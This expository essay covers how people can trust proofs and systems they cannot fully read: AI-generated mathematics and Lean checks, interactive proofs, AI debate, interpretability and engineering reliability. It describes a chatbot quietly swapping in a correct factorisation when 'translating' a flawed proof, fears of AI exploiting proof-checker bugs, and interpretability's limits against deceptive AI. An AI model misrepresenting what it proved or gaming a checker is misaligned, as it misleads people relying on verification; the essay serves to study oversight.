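William Thurston had a different reason for wanting proofs that people can follow. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he held that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because mathematicians wanted to know why it was true, and had little to do with doubts that it was. Early in his career he proved a rapid series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon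 left the field, partly because his papers conveyed little of how he thought. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining the background, and many others built on his work.

Whether a checked proof is enough depends on what someone wants from it. An engineer who only needs the theorem to be true can use the result and ignore the proof, but a mathematician who wants to solve the next problem usually needs to understand the ideas in the proof.

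Checking a proof by machine can also help people understand it. In December 2020, Peter Scholze was not entirely sure of his proof of a theorem that he thought might be his most important, and he asked for a machine check (Quanta Magazine, 2021). A group of mathematicians rewrote the proof for the proof assistant Lean. Scholze later said that answering their questions had taught him what made the argument work, a benefit that depended on people doing the rewriting.

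### Hundreds of proofs at once

In 2026, AI systems began to produce mathematics faster than people could read it. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

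Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives 300 results, and The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* quotes The Economist's figure of 127 papers. The counts may differ because some are of papers and others of results.

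A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It also revised 14 others (Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about the results without a Lean proof.

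*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system that searches for mistakes in proofs and that reported a nontrivial one in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. The *Notes* also describe a proof that OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired after OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, another OpenAI product, found nothing wrong with the repaired proof, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. Several approving reviews from similar AI systems may therefore provide little more evidence than one, as with human reviewers who share habits of reasoning.

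Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Others have been more rewarding, including one on the *Riemann hypothesis*, a conjecture from 1859 that certain numbers, which govern how the primes are distributed, all lie on a single line. The manuscript claims the weaker result that they all lie within a certain strip. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through this proof. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches 38 of the 372 families for methods that mathematicians could use elsewhere, although it notes that experts still need to check its findings.

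### Proving something other than what the paper claims

A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem Paul Erdős had posed about writing numbers as sums of powers. The proof was valid, but the statement it proved allowed the number 1 to count as a power. An earlier and harder version of the problem, which did not allow this, had been unsolved for decades and remained open.

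In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper claiming to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, together with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the Lean proof does not follow the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate differs in both what it states and how it is proved.

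They give a simple example of how this can happen. A user gave a chatbot a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but this product equals −1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original proof was sound.

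Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the code does solve the problem, people can rely on the theorem without relying on the paper. But anyone who uses one of the paper's lemmas elsewhere needs a separate reason to believe that lemma.

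The same article describes a claimed proof that outsiders cannot check at all. OpenAI says that its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound, but it has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI system, Claude. He published a short note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Reading those lines at one per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

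A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they explain what they had checked:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in the library, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.
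- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the library's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check mattered because researchers had found several bugs in Lean's checkers earlier in the year, often with the help of AI. Some people feared that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen a system do this unless somebody asked it to. He had recently written one of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

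This is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true. Unlike the Martians, who had to trust Simon, these mathematicians could check Claude's work with tools it had not written. A successful check does not mean that anyone understands the proof, however. Alpöge said that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*). James Maynard, a number theorist, said that somebody must still find the essential ideas in the code to explain why the theorem is true (IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*). A new principle can shorten a proof enormously, so a shorter proof may exist, but the Lean check does not show where to look for one.

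### When checking is easier than producing

The checkers had to verify every one of Alpöge's 17 million lines, but some answers can be checked much more quickly. It takes a moment to confirm that a completed sudoku obeys the rules, however long it took to solve. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a less obvious example.

Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the standard method takes 1,000³ = 10⁹ multiplications of individual numbers. To test the claim with less computation, a checker picks a list r of 1,000 random 0s and 1s. She multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C is correct, the two answers always agree.

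For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose C wrongly has 51 in place of 50.

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

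At least half of the possible lists reveal the error, whatever the size of the tables. If C has a wrong entry in some column, changing the corresponding digit of r changes the difference between the two answers, so the answers can agree for at most one of the digit's two values.

Each test multiplies a table by a list three times, which takes 3 × 10⁶ multiplications of numbers. Twenty tests take 6 × 10⁷, about a seventeenth as many as multiplying the tables. The chance that all twenty miss an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. The checker learns almost nothing about where the numbers in C came from, and she does not need to trust whoever supplied them. But she must choose r after she receives C, because someone who knew her choices in advance could design errors that pass.

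### Questioning a more powerful prover

*Interactive proofs* extend this use of surprise questions to far harder problems. Suppose a formula has 50 on/off switches, and a prover claims to know how many of the 2⁵⁰ settings (about 10¹⁵) satisfy it. Trying them all would take the checker far too long, so she rewrites the formula as a polynomial that equals 1 for each setting that satisfies it and 0 for the rest. The number of satisfying settings is then the sum of the polynomial's values over all the settings.

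The prover sends a short polynomial h(x), which is supposed to give the sum over the other 49 switches when the first is set to x. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) equals the claimed total. She then picks a random number r from a huge range and asks the prover to justify the value of h(r) in the same way, with 49 switches left. After 50 rounds no switches remain, and she can calculate the last value herself.

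A prover who lies about the total must also send a false h. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the random r almost certainly leaves him with another false value to justify. This continues until the last round, when the checker calculates the correct value and detects the lie. If each polynomial has a degree of at most 3 and r is chosen from about 10¹⁸ numbers, his chance of going undetected is less than one in 10¹⁵.

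In 1990 Adi Shamir built on this method to prove a theorem known as *IP = PSPACE*. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe. ("Reasonable" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) IP contains the problems for which an untrusted prover with unlimited power can convince a checker who has only a reasonable amount of time. Shamir proved that the two classes contain the same problems, so a weak checker who asks the right questions can rely on answers to problems she could never solve herself.

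The method works only for questions that somebody has stated exactly, and nobody knows how to turn a question like "Is this a good plan for the hospital?" into a polynomial.

### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, a way to apply the idea to questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems defend different answers, and a person decides which has argued better. Training each system to win rewards it for exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them.

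Suppose one system claims that a list of a million numbers adds up to a certain total, and the other disagrees. The first must state the running total at the halfway point. If the second disputes that figure, they continue with the first half of the list, and otherwise with the second half. After about 20 rounds, only one addition is left for the judge to check. In the same way, a debate about a hospital plan might narrow to whether one ward has enough nurses on Sundays.

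Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with a reasonable amount of time can decide any question in PSPACE by judging a debate in which both sides argue perfectly. A judge who reads only a single written argument is limited to *NP*, the class of questions for which a short proof can establish a "yes". NP is thought to be much smaller than PSPACE. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 89 per cent when two competing systems chose them.

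Wentworth argues that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. People who think it is often have NP in mind, which by definition contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that stops, for example, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops. Wentworth's everyday example is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows air out of the building and so draws warm air in from outside. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and give it good reviews, although a two-hose model would cool the room better. Christiano thought that Wentworth exaggerated the difference, but the example shows that people may be unable to judge a product even after using it all summer if they don't know what to measure.

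The objection refutes the general claim but does less damage to the practical proposal, because people can often insist on answers that are easy to check. A customer, for example, can refuse any program that comes without a proof. Doing so excludes some good answers. It also requires someone to know which check to ask for, which in debate is the opposing system's job.

### Flaws that neither side can find

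The opposing system may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters, and called it *obfuscated arguments*.

Suppose a system claims that a 600-digit number has no factors. It divides the possible factors into two ranges, claims that neither contains one, and then divides each range in the same way. Its opponent can quickly test whether the number has factors and learn that it does, but the test doesn't reveal what they are, so the opponent doesn't know which range to challenge. Finding a factor could take about a thousand correct guesses in a row, so the opponent would almost certainly fail to expose the false claim this way. Here the opponent could simply present the test instead, but a long argument about medicine or engineering may have no such shortcut. The judge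 can't reject every long argument either, because some are correct.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution called *prover-estimator debate* in 2025. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The estimator does not have to find the flaw. If neither can identify which one of a hundred claims is false, the estimator can give each a 99 per cent chance of being true, and the prover has no good way to challenge these probabilities.

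The three researchers proved that honesty can be a winning strategy in this game without requiring far more computing power than the opponent has. The main condition is that a true claim must have a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A chain of 1,000 independent steps that must all be correct is not stable, because lowering each step's chance of being correct from 100 to 99.9 per cent lowers the chance that they all are to 37 per cent. An argument that draws on several independent kinds of evidence is more likely to be stable, because one weak part does not ruin it. It is unclear how many important truths have stable arguments, and the judge must still be right about the small questions at the end.

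### How human judges perform

Theorems about debate assume a reliable judge. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that researchers have examined human judgement far too little, although it guides every stage of training and monitoring AI systems. It lists five bottlenecks: biased judgement that depends on context, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of the expertise to check answers. Debate mainly addresses attention and expertise, so a biased judge could still pick the wrong winner after a perfect debate.

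Experiments on whether debate helps people judge answers have had mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and her colleagues found that short written debates did not help people answer hard questions about a passage they had little time to read. Later experiments used longer exchanges and hid the passage from the judges, though the debaters could quote from it. In 2023 Julian Michael and his colleagues had people debate such questions, and the judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. In 2024 Akbir Khan and his colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help.

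These judges had no strong opinions about the answers. In 2025, Salman Rahman and his colleagues tested people who did, using disputed claims about COVID-19. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from a single system. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics, so debate was less helpful to the people whose prior beliefs were more often wrong.

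The judges in the hidden-passage experiments could have answered most of the questions if they had been able to read the passages, and a debater could often expose a false claim by quoting one sentence. But someone judging a proof that is beyond them could have every page and still be unable to tell which debater is right. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and his colleagues compared the two situations, using weak language models to judge stronger ones. Debate clearly helped when the judge could not see the text, but on problems in mathematics, programming and logic it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

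## When is partial understanding of a system enough?

Most systems people rely on have no proof to check and no opposing expert to point out their faults. Pilots, doctors and programmers work every day with systems they only partly understand, usually without trouble. Occasionally, something they don't understand causes a disaster. Whether it does depends on how the system's parts affect one another and on what people need the system to do.

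### Watches, rooms and thermometers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tells a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning them both. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

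Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a chance of 0.99^1000, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 groups per watch, but he has a 90 per cent chance (0.99^10) of completing each one without interruption. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long, but he counted only five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, and most of them run to all ten. An exact calculation gives about 2.3 million additions per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000.

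Simon used the story to explain why so many complex things are made of stable parts, which are themselves made of smaller stable parts. Of all possible complex forms, these are the ones that have had time to evolve. They are also easier to understand because they are often nearly decomposable, with strong interactions inside each part and weak ones between parts.

"The Architecture of Complexity" by Herbert Simon gives the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach the same temperature in a few hours, while differences between rooms last for days. After those first hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. In general, each part of such a system behaves almost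 independently for a short time, and over a longer time it depends on the others only through totals or averages.

Dividing a system into nearly independent groups of parts reduces how much a person has to consider at once. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might affect each other. If the parts form ten such groups of ten, a person can study the 45 pairs inside each group separately and then the 45 pairs of groups, 495 in total.

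Simon granted that very few of all conceivable systems have this property, though he thought it common in nature and in organisations. Even his example of an economy needs an exception, because consumer spending is strongly linked to most industries. The approximation also gets worse over time, so someone who ignores the other rooms can predict a room's temperature well for tonight but not for next week.

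### Falsehoods that help

Simon mentions another useful simplification, the theory of perfect (or ideal) gases. It treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another, which is not true of any real gas. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that such falsehoods can be part of understanding, not just placeholders until scientists find something better. On her view, the ideal gas helps physicists understand real gases because it shows how pressure depends on temperature and volume, a pattern real gases share, without the details that would obscure it.

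Philosophers who think that understanding must consist of truths reply that physicists don't believe the false parts of the ideal gas law. They say physicists understand how closely real gases follow the law and under what conditions. The disagreement matters little in practice, because on either view people need to know when the law's errors become harmful. At 20 °C, carbon dioxide turns to liquid at about 57 times atmospheric pressure. An ideal gas could never do this because its molecules don't attract each other, so an engineer who knew the law but not its limits wouldn't expect the carbon dioxide to liquefy.

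### Margins, tests and corrections

Engineers often allow for what they don't know by leaving a margin. If a cable can hold 1,000 kilograms and the heaviest expected load is 200, an error of 50 kilograms in either figure hardly matters. Within the cable's normal range, a small change in load produces only a small change in strain. The computer scientist David Parnas argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), a set of essays on missile defence, that margins work less well for software because a program moves among a vast number of separate states and lacks this smoothness. For example, a program that stores a count in a certain 16-bit format works up to 32,767 and fails at 32,768.

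People can learn a lot about a program by testing it, even if they don't know how it works. If 3,000 cases chosen at random from normal use all pass, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one use in 1,000 will fail. To be equally confident that fewer than one in a billion will fail, they would need about three billion passes. Both figures apply only to uses like the ones they tested.

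Parnas thought most software had become usable through trial and error. Companies release a program once testers are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy managers, and users learn to avoid the errors that remain. How well this works depends on feedback. Simon illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500, because he can solve one dial at a time. Programmers have a similar advantage when they can test each part of a program separately.

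### A program that had to work the first time

In 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative needed software to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at them. Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, joined a panel that advised the project on computing. He resigned in June 1985 because he believed nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software.

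The size of the program was only one of his reasons. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could change when it attacked. Nobody could test the program under realistic conditions before a war, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to correct it. Programmers can test ordinary military software under realistic conditions and correct it in use. They fly out by helicopter to fix programs on Navy ships, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

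Engineers can design software to keep working when some of its components fail, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions:

- Past experience shows which failures are likely.
- Failures are rare and independent of one another.
- The system has capacity to spare.
- Missing a deadline does no lasting harm.

The missile-defence program would have met none of them. A project official was convinced that computer simulations could provide realistic tests, but a simulation includes only the enemy tactics its designers thought of.

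The computer scientist John McCarthy objected in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true of particular programs, and engineers have since verified programs much larger than those Parnas had seen, which were under 500 lines. But Parnas also argued that a proof of any program, whatever its size, needs a specification, and that nobody knew enough about the enemy's weapons to write one that people could trust.

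### Accidents that nobody could see coming

In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The indicator on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak, and about half of the reactor core melted.

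The sociologist Charles Perrow began his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) with this accident. He argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two properties. One is *complex interaction*, in which parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. The other is *tight coupling*, in which events follow each other too quickly for anyone to work out what is wrong. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a timetabling mistake does little harm. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can easily trace how its parts interact. A nuclear plant has both properties, and adding safety devices may not help, because each device creates new interactions.

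Todd La Porte and other researchers in California replied to Perrow with studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to have both properties and yet have very few serious accidents. Their crews practise constantly, and on a carrier's deck even junior sailors can halt a landing that looks unsafe. Perrow's claim is hard to refute, since a good record may only mean that the accident has not happened yet. But the studies suggest that practice and the power to halt an operation can make up for much of what crews don't understand about the system.

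### Code that people no longer read closely

Someone may understand a system well enough to run it but not well enough to change it. Naur held that a program's theory exists in its builders' minds, and one of his supporting examples was a factory-monitoring program of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since its design. Other groups ran particular installations with full documentation and guidance from the program's producer. They regularly had problems because they misunderstood the documentation, and the first group could easily resolve them.

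Naur concluded that a new team cannot recover a program's theory from documents alone, and would usually do better to rewrite the program. He called such recovery "strictly impossible", which goes further than his cases show. He also allowed that a new team might, with considerable effort, arrive at a different theory, and that theory could be good enough. His cases do show that knowledge of a program can be enough for daily use but not for repairs.

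AI tools now let companies produce code faster than their programmers can study it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. The company roughly reached the goal after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

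The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on no more changes than before but approved about twice as many without comment, though such an approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

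This did no obvious damage. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They cannot rule out a slow one, because these measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. The measures also would not reveal a loss of what Naur called the program's theory, which can go unnoticed until somebody asks for a difficult change.

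Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 per cent in codebases started since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. We would expect this difference if older code depends more on unwritten knowledge, but the newer codebases also use more modern technology, which may explain it instead. Other research that He and colleagues cite is mixed. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues found that AI assistants weakened developers' understanding and sense of ownership of their code. Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help, and found no sign that this code was harder to maintain.

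### What a partial explanation can guarantee

Training sets a neural network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it does. Nobody chooses them individually, so the network's builders don't have a theory of how it works. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from the weights which algorithm a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much this knowledge helps in proving guarantees about a network's performance.

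Researchers trained 151 tiny networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks used a simplified form of the transformer, the design behind most language models. On average, they were right for 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs. Someone who knows nothing about how a network works can prove its accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. This method quickly becomes infeasible for longer lists, because a list of 20 numbers would have about 10³⁶ possible inputs.

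The networks give larger numbers more *attention*. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 12 gets about 12 times as much as 10. The networks then copy the numbers in proportion to their attention, so the largest usually dominates.

Even an outline of this mechanism makes a much shorter proof possible. Attention produces a weighted average, and if everything in an average favours the right answer, the average does too. So, roughly, a network that handles certain simple inputs correctly must also handle mixtures of them correctly. For the list [5, 9, 40, 12], it is enough to check lists made up of 40, 12 and 5 and lists made up of 40, 12 and 9. The final number, here 12, stays in last place because it has a special role in the calculation. The proof counts a mixed list as wrong whenever one of the simple lists behind it might fail, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower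 than the network's true accuracy.

Because small numbers get little attention, a still shorter proof groups many of them together and assumes the worst case.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simple lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for conditions that parts share | 2 million | 34.9% |

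The last two rows differ because the better proof first accounts for what two parts of the network have in common, which requires almost no extra computation. A proof that considers the parts separately can add together worst cases that could never occur at once. Suppose that a kiosk sells umbrellas and ice cream. Sales of both depend on the weather. The worst day for umbrellas is sunny and the worst day for ice cream is wet, so adding the two worst results describes a day that could never happen.

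Small gaps in an explanation can also add up to a large one. If each of ten steps can throw a result off by up to 10 per cent, the final result could be 159 per cent too high, although errors in different directions would usually cancel. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several parts of the attention calculation separately. The worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

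These results concern what people can prove about a network, which is less than they can reasonably expect of it. A network guaranteed to be right at least 35 per cent of the time is right more than 99 per cent of the time, and the explanation of how it gets the answers is mostly correct. Partial understanding was enough to predict the network's behaviour, but proving it required either accepting a weaker guarantee or doing much more computation.

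*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism, since a better explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since obtained useful guarantees for networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of hours on a clock, and related operations. More detailed explanations did give better guarantees. But people wrote those proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* explores whether such proofs could start from a *crosscoder*, a tool that automatically breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features.

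Another approach is to give up worst-case guarantees and estimate what a network will typically do. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a paper by researchers supported by the Alignment Research Center, estimates the average output of a simple type of network from its weights, more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. The networks had random weights and no training, so we don't yet know whether the method works on trained networks.

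### How complete does an explanation have to be?

In larger networks, researchers often look for a *circuit*, a set of connected components that produces a particular behaviour. A network with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of components, or more than 10³⁰. In 2025 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search are computationally intractable even in simple networks, and that for many of them guaranteeing an approximate answer is no easier. They also identified more modest questions that a computer can answer efficiently.

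These are worst-case results, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to explain. Practical methods give up the guarantee of finding the best circuit and run much faster. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines, instead of doubling with each new one. However, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that researchers can find several different circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they carry out the analysis, and that some methods can find only algorithms that someone specified in advance.

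Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete explanation. In 2025 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that interpretability would not reliably detect a deceptive AI system, because failing to find deception does not show there is none. He recommended interpretability as one safeguard among several, and later that year his team turned from near-complete reverse engineering towards partial explanations that help with specific tasks. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious goal, citing progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. It is hard to say how near that goal is. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the field largely qualitative and notes that it has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

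How complete an explanation must be depends on the claim it has to support. Researchers can show that a network contains a mechanism for recognising faces by finding one, without explaining the rest of the network. But to show that it contains no mechanism for deceiving people, they have to account for everything it might do, because any part they cannot explain might contain one. An incomplete explanation can therefore reveal a danger, but it is weak evidence that a network is safe.

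### Four conditions that people can test

People cannot rely on their feeling of understanding to judge whether they understand a system well enough, because they overrate their knowledge even of zips and toilets. The successes and failures above suggest four conditions they can check instead.

For partial understanding to be enough, the part engineers don't understand should have only weak effects on the rest of the system. They can test this by disabling or altering one part and measuring the effects elsewhere for as long as they intend to rely on the system. They also need to check that failures are independent. If two pumps each fail one time in 100 and nothing links them, they fail together one time in 10,000. If they share a power supply that fails one time in 500, they fail together at least 20 times as often. Connections between parts deserve particular attention, because that is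 where Fonseca's team found most of the bugs in verified systems.

Mistakes should also be recoverable, which means that people can notice and repair a fault before it does lasting harm. They can measure how long it takes to notice one by planting a harmless fault and waiting for somebody to find it. The operators at Three Mile Island needed more than two hours, which was too long to prevent lasting damage to the reactor. A company that can restore yesterday's version of a website in five minutes needs to understand much less about today's version.

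Test results are a good guide only for inputs similar to those tested. People can record the range of cases they tested and have the system stop or alert a person when a later case falls outside it. Physicists similarly stop using the ideal-gas law when a gas becomes too dense. A change to the system also calls for new tests, even if the inputs stay the same, because the old results came from the earlier version.

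Finally, nothing should be optimising against what people have left out. A program that fails on one input in a trillion will pass any practical number of random tests, but an attacker needs only one such input. An enemy's missile designers would have searched for gaps in the defence software in the same way. Even a planner who means no harm will take money from parks if the goal they are maximising omits parks.

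People can test this condition by hiring someone to look for failures and by measuring what the target omits as pressure to meet it increases. The software company's target counted merged changes but did not measure how closely anyone had examined them. He et al. recommend that companies with such a target also set goals for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and track which code no human reviews any more.

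## Would more intelligent people or AI assistants remove the limit?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that people are not intelligent enough to make a superintelligence safe, at least not soon. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the alignment problem does not look fundamentally unsolvable. But they worry that when people at today's level of intelligence believe they have solved it, their belief is poor evidence. They suggest raising some people's intelligence a step or two beyond that of Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, and giving many such researchers years or decades to work on it. AI companies would have to stop first, because even these researchers probably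 couldn't finish during a race.

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work. He also expected ordinary science to find those ideas within a century if researchers could fail as often as they liked. The limit he describes is one of resources, so he could accept Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers and still expect them to run out of time.

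### How much the pessimists ask for

Yudkowsky said in 2022 that he would accept a system that carried out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He was not asking for provable alignment, exact agreement with human values or absolute certainty. He was pessimistic because he thought existing techniques were not on course to meet even this lower standard.

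Yudkowsky wants a satisfactory outcome and sets the threshold very low. He asked for "justifiable cause to believe" that an AI system would not kill everyone, so it doesn't answer him to say that nobody could ever prove a system safe or write down everything people value. But a modest aim can still require a lot of knowledge. Bridge builders who ask only that the bridge doesn't fall down still have to know how strong the steel is. Similarly, people need some understanding of an AI system to have justifiable cause to believe that it would not kill everyone.

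### A hard problem and unreliable judges

The argument for enhancing human intelligence assumes that the problem is very hard for people as they are, that they can't reliably tell when they have failed to solve it, and that they won't get a second try. All three assumptions are necessary, since people who judged their own work well would know to wait, and people with more tries could learn from their mistakes.

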